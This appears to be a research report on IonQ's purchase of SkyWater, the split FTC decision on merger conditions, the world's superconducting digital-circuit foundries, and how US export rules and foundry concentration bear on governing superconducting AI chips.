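IonQ builds quantum computers from trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. On 26 January 2026 it announced that it would buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion, paying $15 in cash and $20 in IonQ stock for each share. IonQ expected to develop its chips faster because it would get wafers back sooner and could try several prototypes at once. SkyWater was to become a wholly owned subsidiary but continue to serve other customers.

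Staff at the FTC, which reviews large US mergers, opened a detailed investigation and spent months negotiating conditions with IonQ. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, was privately pressing for such conditions. He wanted IonQ to guarantee that competitors could still get chips from SkyWater, mainly to protect the government's new investments in quantum companies, some of which compete with IonQ. His office also sponsors MIT Lincoln Laboratory's development of digital superconducting circuits.

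Ferguson agreed that the deal needed conditions, and IonQ was willing to accept them. But the FTC had only two commissioners, because President Trump had fired two Democrats the year before and a third Republican had left. The other commissioner, Mark Meador, also a Republican, refused to support the order. A tied vote isn't enough for the FTC to impose conditions or challenge a merger, as WilmerHale's *The FTC's Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* explains.

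The FTC ended the waiting period early on 28 July, and IonQ completed the purchase on 31 July without conditions. The two commissioners published their reasons the same day. The review took about six months, and WilmerHale says similarly complex reviews often take nine to twelve months or longer.

### Ferguson's case for conditions

*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) argues that the merger might substantially lessen competition for a few years. One way is foreclosure, which in competition law means denying or delaying rivals' access to an input they need. IonQ could put competitors' wafers at the back of the queue without refusing them outright, and any company that wanted to leave would need time to adapt its designs and another foundry with free capacity. Ferguson thought a sudden switch could add many months to a project even if other foundries were readily available. Companies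 with chips already in development at SkyWater would suffer the most.

The other danger was that IonQ could use the technical secrets of SkyWater's customers against them. SkyWater develops, tests and makes chips to each customer's requirements, so it has to know a good deal about what its customers are planning. Even if IonQ never misused this information, customers might share less with SkyWater or stop investing in joint work because they feared it would.

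Ferguson was also worried about national security. If IonQ's rivals lost months and IonQ's own computer then failed for some unrelated reason, the country could fall behind in a technology that might break widely used encryption. This would take several strokes of bad luck at once, so the scenario is probably more useful as an argument for modest precautions than as a forecast.

The proposed order would have required SkyWater to treat IonQ's rivals fairly and give them equal access to chips and infrastructure. It would have barred key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and a competitor's. If a customer wanted to leave, SkyWater would have had to help with the transfer. An arbitrator would have settled disputes, and an outside monitor would have checked compliance. The order would also have protected whistleblowers, required staff training and made SkyWater explain the terms to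 new customers. IonQ would have had to notify the FTC before buying another foundry within a set period.

Ferguson did not want to sue to block the merger. The risk was temporary, and the deal could help IonQ build a useful machine sooner. The government had also lost four of the five court cases it had brought since 2017 against vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of the same supply chain. An agreed order would have avoided a trial, but Ferguson needed Meador's vote for it.

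### Meador's case against them

Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, accepts that foreclosure was worth investigating but finds too little evidence that the deal would harm competition, mainly because of market share. Under its guidelines, the FTC presumes a problem when a merger could foreclose at least 50% of a market, and courts in related cases have usually wanted at least 30 to 40%. SkyWater had eight quantum customers at the end of 2025, several of them apparently new that year, and Meador judged that they made up only a small fraction of the 50% threshold.

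Meador gives no calculation, and the result depends heavily on which companies one counts. The statement's footnotes cite estimates ranging from two dozen to about 80 manufacturers of commercial quantum processors. If every company counted equally, SkyWater's eight customers would be 33% of the smaller group or 10% of the larger one. These figures are crude because some of the eight may not sell processors yet, IonQ may be one of the eight, and a proper market share would weight companies by output or spending. But 33% is not a small fraction of 50%, so Meador's conclusion is weaker if the market is defined narrowly.

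Whatever its market share, a supplier can also matter if its customers have no good substitute. Meador found no evidence that SkyWater was such a "must have" supplier, citing companies with their own manufacturing, other commercial foundries, and facilities at national laboratories such as Sandia and Argonne. Meador also noted that different quantum computers need different chips and manufacturing methods.

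That last point counts against Meador's list of alternatives. A company with a niobium process can't move it to a factory for photonic chips, so any one customer may have very few foundries to choose from even if the industry has many. Meador also lists D-Wave among the companies with significant manufacturing resources of their own. D-Wave may well have some, but SkyWater makes its annealing processors.

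Meador's argument about motive is stronger. SkyWater earns money from outside customers and is worth more if they trust it, so IonQ has a reason to keep it open to them. Customers can also protect themselves with contracts. According to a July report by the Capitol Forum, a news service that Meador cites, the federal investments had eased some companies' concerns about the merger.

### The evidence and the long run

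Neither statement includes enough evidence to show how dangerous the merger was. Ferguson relied on the staff's confidential investigation, and the public sources in his footnotes are fairly general. His source for the claim that foundry capacity grows slowly is a 2021 trade association article about that year's chip shortage. He does not name a customer that would have been stranded or estimate how long a particular transfer would take. Meador had public evidence of a large and varied industry, but little on how quickly any one SkyWater customer could leave.

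QuamCore's contract offers some outside support for Ferguson's estimate. It allows 12 to 18 months for test chips and a first demonstration, even though SkyWater already had superconducting modules. A company that had to repeat this work at another foundry could easily lose a year.

The commissioners disagreed much less about the long run. Ferguson called the long-term risk low because customers could move gradually and nothing suggested that other foundries would be worse. Meador also thought any harm would be short-lived. Both counted on the two foundries the government had agreed to support. They mainly disagreed about whether IonQ should have to follow rules for the few years until those foundries were ready.

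Both may have been too confident about the new foundries. When the FTC decided, Anderon's award was still only a letter of intent, and the final agreement came seven weeks later. A customer who leaves SkyWater to avoid IonQ might also end up at Anderon, which belongs to IBM, another seller of quantum computers. GlobalFoundries does not sell quantum computers and could be a more neutral supplier, but its plant has to serve five kinds of hardware. New foundries will reduce dependence on SkyWater only if they accept the processes customers need and customers trust them.

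### How much of this applies to digital circuits

The commissioners considered quantum computing as a whole and made no finding about digital superconducting circuits. Meador's argument about alternatives is much weaker for these circuits because SkyWater and SEEQC are the only companies in the United States known to offer multilayer niobium processes to paying customers, and SEEQC is short of money. Losing access to SkyWater would therefore be a much bigger problem for a company designing a large SFQ chip than for the average quantum company.

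The new foundries are also less reassuring for digital circuits. Anderon's first wafers are for qubits and their supporting parts, and the Commerce Department describes the GlobalFoundries plant as a foundry for quantum computers. Either might add digital circuits later, since both will have some of the right tools and staff, but neither has announced plans to.

On the other hand, IonQ has little reason to shut out a company that makes superconducting AI chips, because the two would not compete and IonQ would normally want the revenue. Such a customer might still have to wait if IonQ's own projects needed the same machines, but that is a smaller risk than deliberate exclusion. QuamCore, however, needs SkyWater's SFQ circuits to build a quantum computer that would compete with IonQ's, so both of Ferguson's concerns apply to it.

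The dispute is also relevant to AI hardware because the government could not secure access to an American factory through merger review, even though IonQ had been willing to accept the Pentagon's conditions. The government can also get digital circuits for its own use from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an option most private companies lack. The conditions failed on a tied vote at an agency with three empty seats, so a full commission might decide a similar case differently.

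### SkyWater's offer to outsiders and D-Wave's new contract

On 8 September 2026 SkyWater launched a business called Quantum Solutions to develop and make chips for quantum computers, networks and sensors. Its superconducting platform, SC250, is for dense wiring and control circuits at low temperatures. SkyWater (2026) does not give the number of niobium layers or the critical current density, so it isn't clear whether the platform could make SFQ logic of any size.

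The first customer SkyWater announced for SC250 was Qolab, a superconducting quantum computing company co-founded by the Nobel laureate John Martinis. Qolab wants to fit costly control components into one compact package. The announced multi-year agreement covers standard wafer services, defined production terms and joint capacity planning. SkyWater usually develops a private process for each customer, so a standard one should make it easier for new customers to start. The agreed production terms could also give Qolab some of the protection that Ferguson wanted to require.

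SkyWater also promises to keep customers' projects separate and protect their information through its existing "firewalling practices". The proposed order had similar aims but added a monitor and arbitration. For now, a customer that suspects IonQ of seeing its designs has to rely on its contract, ordinary law and SkyWater's promises.

Mihir Bhaskar, who runs Quantum Solutions, was previously IonQ's senior vice president of research and development. In SkyWater's *I Spent a Decade Waiting on Quantum Wafers*, he writes that he wants to serve the whole quantum industry and that it helps to combine quantum specialists and factory staff in "one team". That could well produce better chips, but IonQ's competitors may worry about how much he remembers of IonQ's plans and how much IonQ could learn of theirs. Ferguson's rule about key employees was meant for situations like this.

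D-Wave stayed with SkyWater, signing a multi-year manufacturing agreement in October that extends their existing work (Prior, 2026, *D-Wave Quantum (NYSE: QBTS) Signs Multiyear Foundry Deal*). Prior's article does not give the price, the number of wafers, the end date or any confidentiality terms. The agreement fits Meador's view that customers can protect themselves through contracts. It also fits Ferguson's view, because a company that can't leave quickly has good reason to secure its place for several years. The terms would show which view is more accurate, particularly if they include priority for D-Wave's wafers or help with moving to another foundry.

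Federal money may now help improve a process that runs in IonQ's factory. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with D-Wave* (2026), D-Wave's $100 million award pays for better insulators, cleaner boundaries between materials and denser packaging, and the government receives a stake in D-Wave in return. D-Wave is also developing fabrication methods elsewhere through its subsidiary Quantum Circuits, which received a second year of funding through the defence hub NORDTECH, where SEEQC is also working, according to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Awarded Year 2 Microelectronics Commons Project Funding* (2026). That project covers materials and manufacturing for error-corrected qubits, so it is unlikely to give D-Wave a second source of annealing processors soon.

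## Who runs each line and who may use it in December 2026

IonQ's purchase of SkyWater changed the owner of one superconducting line but not the number of lines. The table compares the main lines as of early December 2026. Circuit size is the number of Josephson junctions in the largest working digital circuit made public for each line.

| Line | Country | Operator | Main funder | Wafer (mm) | Superconducting layers | Largest digital circuit | Who may order |
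|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | US | MIT, under an Air Force contract | Defence and intelligence agencies | 200 | 8 or 9, niobium | 809,000 (shift register) | Teams with a US government sponsor |
| Elmsford | US | SEEQC | Private investors | 150 | 4 to 8, niobium | About 12,000 (HYPRES years) | Paying customers |
| Bloomington | US | SkyWater, owned by IonQ | Its customers | 200 | 6 advertised, niobium | Unknown | Paying customers, often with their own process |
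| Boulder | US | NIST | US government | Unknown | 4, niobium | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qufab | Japan | AIST | Japanese government | 100 | 4 on offer, up to 10, niobium | About 70,000 (shift register) | Japanese and foreign users, for research |
| Shanghai | China | SIMIT | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 100 | 7, niobium | About 1,000 (arithmetic unit) | Chinese institutes and scientific partners |
| Jena | Germany | Leibniz IPHT | Unknown | Unknown | 3, niobium | Unknown | Unknown |
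| VTT | Finland | VTT | Unknown | Unknown | 2, niobium | None known | Customers of the Canadian broker CMC |
| Leuven | Belgium | imec | A Florida county, US agencies and others | 300 | 3, NbTiN | Unknown | Development partners |
| Anderon | US | IBM | IBM and the US government | 300 | Unknown | None known | Paying customers, for quantum chips |

Shift registers are much easier to make than logic, so the two largest numbers overstate how large a logic circuit Lincoln and AIST can make. AIST's largest processor had 33,467 junctions. AIST made both of its circuits on the CRAVITY line, before rebuilding it as Qufab. The table leaves out D-Wave's annealers from Bloomington because they are quantum devices.

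AIST's research-only restriction predates the 2026 terms. It was already in the call for designs that closed in July 2025, according to Qufab's *News & Information* (2025).

SkyWater may be able to make more complex circuits than its six-layer offer suggests. It advertises more than ten metal layers, though some of these may not be niobium. It also has an ASML lithography machine that prints lines down to 55 nanometres and can stitch exposures into a pattern 6 inches square. That is about 27 times the area of the largest single exposure on a standard scanner, which could help because superconducting circuits take up so much room.

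### Boulder, Jena and Northrop Grumman

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed an SFQ process in Boulder, Colorado, for its own measurement work. *Fabrication of High-Speed and High-Density Single-Flux-Quantum Circuits at NIST* (Olaya, Dresselhaus and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal as a synthesizer that produces gigahertz signals with exactly known voltages. The synthesizer relies on the same principle as the voltage standards HYPRES sold.

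NIST's junctions have barriers of amorphous silicon mixed with some niobium, instead of aluminium oxide. The niobium content sets how well the barrier conducts, which makes the junctions self-shunted. Lincoln is still looking for a good junction of this kind for SFQ7ee. *Scalable, High-Speed, Digital Single-Flux-Quantum Circuits at NIST* (Hopkins, Castellanos Beltran and colleagues, 2017) reports a process with four niobium layers and partial planarization. For IARPA's C3 programme, NIST built equipment to test cold circuits at up to 26 GHz. Both papers are nine years old, and it is unclear whether NIST still makes SFQ circuits or would make them for anyone else.

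FLUXONICS, the European foundry that Ortlepp and Uhlmann counted as active in 2008, is a network rather than a single plant. The *scenet roadmap*, a European survey edited by Rogalla, lists the foundry's address as Germany's national metrology institute in Braunschweig. The Jena institute now called Leibniz IPHT made the wafers, and the university in nearby Ilmenau designed and maintained the standard cell library.

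The Jena process is simple, with a ground plane and two wiring layers. TU Ilmenau gives its critical current density as 1 kiloampere per square centimetre, a tenth of Lincoln's usual value, so a 100-microampere junction needs 10 square micrometres instead of one. The process is adequate for small circuits and for teaching circuit design, but it would be a poor basis for a large processor. The cell library is still online, though this doesn't prove anyone can still order wafers.

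Even less is known about Northrop Grumman, the defence company where the Herrs worked before joining imec. In *Reproducible Operating Margins on a 72,800-Device Digital Superconducting Chip* (2015), its researchers reported shift registers of that size in reciprocal quantum logic, larger than any digital circuit published from SEEQC or SIMIT. They may not have needed their own line for this, since a defence contractor with a government sponsor can use Lincoln's. It is not public whether the company has a working digital line in 2026, so the counts below leave it out.

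Only SEEQC, AIST and Lincoln clearly still make digital circuits for outsiders, though SIMIT probably does too. Their terms differ widely. SkyWater is developing an SFQ process for QuamCore but has not yet announced working chips.

### Lines that make junctions but not digital circuits

VTT, Finland's state-owned research company, is easier to buy from than most of the digital lines. Through CMC's *VTT Niobium SWAPS Junction Process*, customers share wafers with one junction layer and one niobium wiring layer, and each customer gets 20 copies of a design. CMC also supplies design kits, checks the layouts, and suggests uses such as magnetic sensors, amplifiers, resonators and qubits. Two layers leave too little room to wire a sizeable digital circuit.

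VTT also coordinates SUPREME, a European Union pilot line for superconducting quantum chips. The project has 23 partners in eight member states, according to Fraunhofer IAF's *EU selects SUPREME consortium to develop the union's superconducting technology*. According to Fraunhofer IPMS's *SUPREME*, it will offer companies and universities regular shared wafer runs, custom work and a single service office. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists European "technology sovereignty" among the project's aims. SUPREME will give European qubit designers an alternative to American foundries, but it has not announced a digital process.

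University groups can make good niobium junctions too. *Fabrication And Characterization Of High-Quality Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Cross-Type Josephson Tunnel Junctions* (Stoll, Reifenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a process at Heidelberg University that uses 3-inch wafers and polishes them flat. With an upper niobium layer 100 nanometres thick, only about 70% of the junctions worked, and 40% of those were low quality. Doubling the thickness raised the yield above 90%, and none of the tested junctions was poor. The researchers suspect that polishing damaged the thinner layer, or even the barrier below it.

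Heidelberg's junctions are meant for sensors. Their critical current density is about 220 amperes per square centimetre, so a junction would need an area of about 23 square micrometres to carry the 50 microamperes that ordinary SFQ logic requires. The yield also fell sharply for junctions less than a micrometre wide. But the process shows that a group can make planarized niobium junctions without any of the American process tools that Lincoln uses. The sputtering machine is Polish, the lithography system German, the etcher British and the polisher Korean, though American companies supplied some of the measuring instruments.

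At least one commercial silicon factory has processed niobium in its ordinary production machines. *High-Q superconducting resonators fabricated in an industry-scale semiconductor-fabrication facility* (Arlt, Houska and colleagues, 2025) describes niobium and tantalum resonators made on a 200-millimetre line at Infineon, the German chipmaker, using only tools that Infineon also uses for semiconductor products. The researchers also made small niobium bridges over the circuits, and all 2,208 that they inspected were intact. This result weakens the argument that contamination rules will keep niobium out of silicon factories, although resonators have no junctions and this process had only two superconducting layers.

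### How many lines there are depends on what they must do

The table counts lines by what they have done or what they offer. It includes Heidelberg University and the National Institute of Metrology in Beijing.

| Capability | Lines | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Have made niobium junction circuits of any kind | At least 10 | US, China, Germany, Japan, Finland |
| Have made niobium SFQ circuits | At least 6 | US, China, Germany, Japan |
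| Have made digital circuits with over 100,000 junctions | 1 | US |
| Sell multilayer niobium processes for commercial use | 2 | US |
| Process superconducting circuits on 300 mm wafers | At least 2 | US, Belgium |

The making of single junctions is not very concentrated. The count of ten is certainly too low, because many other universities make junctions for sensors and qubits. Publicly funded institutions run eight of the ten, and their governments could ask them to make something more ambitious.

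Lincoln is the only line for large digital circuits if "large" means more than 100,000 junctions. Lowering the threshold to 70,000 would add AIST. The metrology institute in Beijing has also passed 100,000, but only in voltage standards. No line is known to have passed 100,000 with a processor rather than a shift register.

A company that wants to sell products can use two lines, SEEQC and SkyWater. A researcher can also use Qufab, and one with the right sponsor can use Lincoln. The two commercial lines are the most fragile part of the supply because both are in the United States, one is short of money, and the other belongs to a quantum computer company.

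The 300-millimetre lines are at imec in Leuven and at IBM's site in Albany, New York. Only imec is developing digital circuits on wafers of this size, and it uses NbTiN rather than niobium. Many more factories could adopt imec's process than already have it.

### What the US export rules cover

Even if a foundry accepts an order, export law may stop it from delivering. The main US rules are in the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The entries below come from the government's online edition, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as of August 2026.

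| Entry | What it covers | Effect on superconducting digital circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001.d | Chips and unfinished wafers | Covers practically every SFQ chip |
| 3E001 and 3E003.c | Know-how | Covers unpublished process knowledge |
| 3A901, 3A904 and 4A906 | Quantum computers, their parts and cooling | Covers some control chips and 4-kelvin coolers |
| 3A090 and 3A001.z | High-performance chips, including AI chips | Would tighten the rules for very large chips |
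| 3B001 and 3B993 | Chipmaking tools | May cover imec's scanners but not Lincoln's stepper |

Entry 3A001.d applies to digital circuits with superconducting gates if the delay of a gate, multiplied by the power it uses, is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The cells in the Ilmenau library can serve as a test. They receive their current from a 2.5-millivolt supply through resistors, which makes them inefficient by SFQ standards. Suppose a gate has ten junctions, each biased at 70 microamperes, and a delay of 10 picoseconds. Ignoring the much smaller switching power, its power is

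P = 10 × (7 × 10⁻⁵ A) × (2.5 × 10⁻³ V) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ W,

and the product of delay and power is

t × P = (10⁻¹¹ s) × (1.8 × 10⁻⁶ W) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J.

This is less than 1/500 of the limit. The gate would fall outside the rule only with a delay of almost 6 nanoseconds, longer than the 3.7-nanosecond cycle of IBM's test computer.

Newer circuits are even further below the limit. *Design and Fabrication of Low-Power Single-Flux-Quantum Circuits Toward Quantum Bit Control* reports designs that use around 1 nanowatt per junction and should run at 10 GHz. Even if a ten-junction gate took a full clock cycle, its power-delay product would be only 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

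The entry has no minimum number of junctions and doesn't mention niobium, so it covers a small adder as well as a large processor, and NbTiN chips as well as niobium ones. A separate note applies the same test to finished and unfinished wafers once their function is settled, so a foundry can't avoid the rule by sending an unfinished one abroad for completion.

A second part of 3A001.d covers superconducting circuits that select frequencies with resonators whose quality factor exceeds 10,000. The quality factor measures how slowly a resonator loses energy. Infineon's resonators had quality factors above a million, so some components for quantum computers could fall under this part even though they have no digital gates.

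The licence requirement for these chips is fairly mild. It exempts many allied countries, and shipments worth up to $3,000 can go to some other countries without a licence. SIMIT faces a much stricter rule because it is on the Entity List. Supplying it with any item covered by US export rules requires a licence.

### Know-how and design kits

US export rules are stricter for the knowledge of how to make these chips than for the chips themselves. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing anything in 3A001, including SFQ chips. Entry 3E003.c adds technology for any other superconducting electronic device, whatever its speed or power. Exporting either kind of technology requires a licence for almost every country except Canada, though many friendly countries qualify for an exception if the recipient gives written assurances. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside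 the United States also counts as an export.

SEEQC's planned transfer of its process to ITRI in Taiwan probably qualifies for the exception, but the assurances would limit where ITRI could pass the technology next. American law may therefore give the US government some control over the Taiwanese line even if SEEQC's contract does not.

The know-how rule, 3E001, excludes technology for many kinds of silicon chip if it has features of 130 nanometres or more and no more than three metal layers. That exclusion doesn't extend to superconducting circuits, so it would not cover someone exporting from the United States a process as basic as SIMIT's Nb03, which has three niobium layers and 1.6-micrometre lines.

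Foreign designers also need the foundry's process design kit. These kits are usually exempt unless they include libraries that implement functions or technologies for items in 3A001. A kit with only layout rules could therefore be easier to export than one with ready-made SFQ gates. A foreign customer might have to design its own gates, which would be possible but take longer.

### The quantum controls of 2024

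In 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and some of their components. The controls apply worldwide, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent rules.

One entry covers CMOS chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below. It doesn't apply to SFQ chips because they use no transistors. The same entry also covers extremely low-noise amplifiers for use below 1 kelvin, which can be made from Josephson junctions. An amplifier from a two-layer line could therefore face a stricter rule than a large digital chip from Lincoln.

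Entry 4A906 covers quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits for the most accurate machines, as well as qubit chips and control components specially designed for them. QuamCore's SFQ controllers, meant for a machine with a million qubits, would very probably be covered, in which case SkyWater may need a licence to send them to QuamCore in Israel. SEEQC's March 2026 chip had only five qubits, but a version designed for a large quantum computer could also be covered. The entry excludes quantum annealers, D-Wave's main product.

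Controls on refrigeration also matter for digital circuits. One covers two-stage pulse-tube coolers, a common type of small refrigerator, if they can remove at least 1.5 watts of heat at 4.2 kelvin. In the Herrs' model, an array of 128 by 128 multiply-accumulate units would produce only about 0.04 watts, or 0.07 with losses in the power network. A cooler below the threshold could remove that much heat, although memory and cables would add more. The control also does not cover the large helium plants that the model assumes for data centres, because they are not pulse-tube coolers.

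### When a superconducting chip would count as an AI chip

The AI-chip rule, 3A090, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length).

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more meets the main threshold. One of the Herrs' 16-bit units, running at 30 GHz, performs 0.03 trillion such operations a second and adds 2 × 0.03 × 16 = 0.96 to a chip's TPP. Reaching 4,800 would take 5,000 units of 14,330 junctions each, or about 72 million junctions. Lincoln's 809,000 junctions would be enough for only 56 units and a TPP of about 54, even if they were as easy to use for logic as for a shift register.

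Future chips could pass the threshold quickly. At the density of imec's 2023 design, 72 million junctions would fit in 0.18 square centimetres. The full 128-by-128 array would have a TPP of about 15,700.

The rule has a gap for superconducting chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. In this range, the rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic chips. But it counts only the area of chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced silicon. A superconducting chip has no transistors, so its counted area would be zero and its performance density would be undefined. This could matter for the first large NbTiN chips, because at imec's 2026 density, the largest chip a standard scanner can expose at once would have about 33 million junctions and a TPP of roughly 2,200.

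The chip would still need a licence for many countries under 3A001.d. If it passed the AI threshold, it would also face the stricter conditions of 3A001.z, which in the August 2026 text require a licence for every destination. That worldwide requirement came from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce, so its practical effect is uncertain.

The AI rules also require a foundry that makes silicon logic at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, to presume that each chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption no longer holds if an approved or authorised designer certifies the chip's performance or if the packaged chip has few enough transistors. Superconducting foundries have no such duty. The Commerce Control List also has no entry for the service of making a chip, so a foreign customer can send a design to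 SEEQC without an export licence, but SEEQC may need one to send back the chips.

### Tools and the rules outside the United States

The US controls on chipmaking tools largely miss niobium lines. The deposition machines in 3B001 are for metals such as cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, which advanced silicon chips use, not for sputtering niobium. The lithography entry in 3B993 applies to machines that can resolve features of 45 nanometres or less and also align layers very accurately. It calculates the resolution as

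R = 0.25 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For Lincoln's 248-nanometre stepper to reach 45 nanometres, NA would have to be 1.38, and it can't exceed 1 in air. Even with 193-nanometre light it would have to be 1.07. Only a scanner that exposes wafers through water can achieve this, and imec uses such scanners for its NbTiN wires. Moving from niobium to NbTiN would therefore make superconducting chips easier to produce in ordinary factories but bring their production under tool controls that niobium lines mostly avoid.

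The European Union and Japan have similar rules on the chips because they belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agrees on a common list of sensitive goods and technology. The superconducting gate limit and the entry on know-how come from that list, so both should also apply to exports from imec and AIST. Japan added its own controls on quantum computers and cryogenic chips in 2024, and the EU followed in 2025. The common list does not include the American thresholds for AI chips. China does not belong to Wassenaar, so only Chinese law restricts what SIMIT can send abroad, unless its chips contain enough American technology to fall under US rules.

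## Whether the concentration could be used to control superconducting AI hardware

Export law lets the US government refuse a licence for a superconducting chip, but a refusal only works if the buyer can't get a suitable chip elsewhere. Researchers have studied this problem closely for silicon AI chips but hardly at all for superconducting ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor or restrict AI chips, leaves out neuromorphic, quantum and optical hardware. There is more writing on chokepoints in quantum computing, including *The Supply Chain Chokepoints in Quantum* (Narang and Levine, 2025), *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026) and *Quantum chokepoints* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026). No published author seems to have taken a position on the digital superconducting foundries, so the arguments below are inferences from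 general theory and from the history of the fabrication lines.

### Four conditions for a control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that make computing hardware easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can find it (detectability), its owner can keep others from using it (excludability), anyone can measure it (quantifiability), and few companies supply it. Silicon AI chips have all four features, but superconducting hardware only partly has them.

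Detectability is the weakest of these properties. The paper's example of a visible AI computer is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A superconducting foundry is much smaller: SEEQC's plant covers 12,000 square feet, and Lincoln's line shares a building with a transistor factory. Outsiders know about most of these lines because their engineers publish papers, but nobody outside Northrop Grumman can say for certain whether it has one.

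The finished computers might be hard to spot too. On the Herrs' assumptions, 20,000 of their 128-by-128 arrays, each about as fast as an H100, would give off only about 1.4 kilowatts of heat at 4 kelvin. A large helium plant could remove that using less than half a megawatt. Memory and data links would add a lot, but electricity use would still be a poorer clue than it is for silicon. Orders for cooling equipment might be a better clue. Removing 1.4 kilowatts would take more than 900 small coolers that each remove 1.5 watts, and Narang and Levine report that Bluefors, the leading maker of quantum refrigerators, had shipped 15,000 cryocoolers by 2025.

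A foundry that has published a recipe, as Lincoln has, can still withhold wafers but can no longer keep the recipe from others. It can also withhold its staff's unpublished experience for as long as they stay.

A foundry can easily count the junctions in a chip design. With imec's logic, a chip needs about 72 million junctions to reach the main US threshold for AI chips. But that threshold is based on multiplications, and *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) warns that rules based on computing thresholds may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. Lincoln estimates that 100 million junctions could make more than ten million artificial neurons, or about ten junctions per neuron. A chip with a million junctions could therefore hold about 100,000 neurons and still have no meaningful score under the rule.

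Two companies sell multilayer niobium processes commercially, and one line has made digital circuits with more than 100,000 junctions. Supply looks as concentrated as in advanced silicon, where the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for outside customers at 10 nanometres and below in 2020. The 2024 paper also describes the silicon supply chain as inelastic, meaning that newcomers can't easily add to it, but it is much less clear that this is true of niobium.

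### The case for control

The US government would start from a strong legal position because both commercial suppliers are on its territory and its export rules already cover their chips and unpublished know-how. Government sponsors also decide whose circuits Lincoln makes and, judging by Holmes, whether it transfers its process to a second supplier. In Japan, AIST already turns away anyone who wants chips for commercial products.

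Few people know how to run these processes. Two engineers carried Japan's process from NEC to AIST over several decades, and imec's whole programme has slightly more than 25 staff. A customer that loses access to such a team can't hire a replacement on the open market. Even for qubit circuits, which have far fewer layers, expensive tooling and specialised processes are a major barrier for researchers, according to MIT News.

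Moving to another foundry is also slow. The FTC's chairman expected a hurried move to delay a quantum company by many months, and SIMIT needed about seven years to develop a planarized process with seven niobium layers. Such delays could matter a great deal if superconducting chips gave their first users a large advantage in AI.

Controls may also be easier to introduce early. The Commerce Department is paying for new foundries now and can write terms into the awards. Few companies have money at stake in superconducting AI chips, so few would fight the rules, whereas a large industry would probably resist any new condition.

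### Refusing, attaching conditions and learning

A foundry's owner, or a government with power over the owner, can refuse to supply wafers, attach conditions to them, or learn what customers are building. These powers correspond roughly to allocation, enforcement and visibility, the three capacities that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says hardware can strengthen.

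Refusing to serve a customer is the strongest form of control a foundry has, but it only works until the customer finds another supplier. After that, the foundry has no influence over the customer. Switching could take a year or more, and a start-up might go bankrupt in that time, but a government could wait or build its own line. Lincoln can't cut off most companies because it doesn't serve them.

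Conditions on buyers could last longer. A foundry might require them to report where their chips go, ban resale or allow inspections. Customers will normally accept such terms if complying costs less than moving to another foundry. Conditions can also protect access, as the FTC's proposed order for SkyWater would have done, but that order failed, which is discouraging for the use of conditions as a control.

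The third lever is probably the most useful. A foundry needs a chip's layout to make it, and its engineers can use the layout to count junctions and recognise large blocks of repeated multipliers. They also know from the order how many wafers the customer wants. A government that received this information would get early warning that superconducting AI chips were becoming practical, without stopping anyone's work.

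It would still miss some things, because the same multiplier array can process radar signals or run a neural network, and a customer could divide a system among several foundries. Customers would also worry about their secrets, especially at a foundry that a competitor owns. At Lincoln the government can learn about designs through the projects it sponsors, but no public rule seems to require SEEQC or SkyWater to report large digital designs.

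### What a refusal would run into

Niobium lines use old tools made by companies in several countries, as Heidelberg University's process shows, so withholding one country's equipment would not stop a new line. China already has a digital line, which SIMIT built before the United States put the institute on the Entity List.

Export controls on dilution refrigerators are a useful precedent. Quantum computers made from superconducting qubits need these refrigerators, which cool chips to thousandths of a kelvin, and only a few Western companies made them well. The United States and several partners restricted their export in a series of controls that ran into early 2024. In ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, co-host Zachary Yerushalmi says China went from having no makers to having more than the rest of the world combined in about two years. The guest, Vidal Bustamante, thinks the controls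 sped this up, but adds that the Chinese companies were not yet producing in volume or matching the leading Western machines.

China might have developed refrigerators anyway, so the controls may be only partly responsible. Still, the case suggests that refusing to supply a specialised product can quickly create new suppliers, even when the product is hard to make. Chinese restrictions could likewise create new suppliers in the US. Vidal Bustamante and Burke report that American customers recently faced restrictions on Chinese wafers of thin-film lithium niobate, a material for optical chips. They propose building US production of such materials for about $100 million to $300 million, which a government can easily afford.

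A refusal today would also not deprive anyone of useful AI hardware. Lincoln starts about 1,000 wafers a year. If it used all of them for arrays like the Herrs', at the density of the 32-bit multiplier designed for its SFQ5ee process, they would hold about 170 arrays. Even if every junction worked and the circuits ran at the Herrs' 30 GHz, a year's output would equal only about 170 H100s, a chip from 2022.

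### Would commercial success end the concentration?

The main objection to using these foundries as a control point is that supply is concentrated because demand is small. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that a commercial line for superconducting or silicon-spin qubits would cost several hundred million dollars or more, which is hard to justify in a market this small. Spread over ten years, a $300 million line would cost $30 million a year before wages and materials, which is 150 times what SEEQC earned from fully commercial products in 2025.

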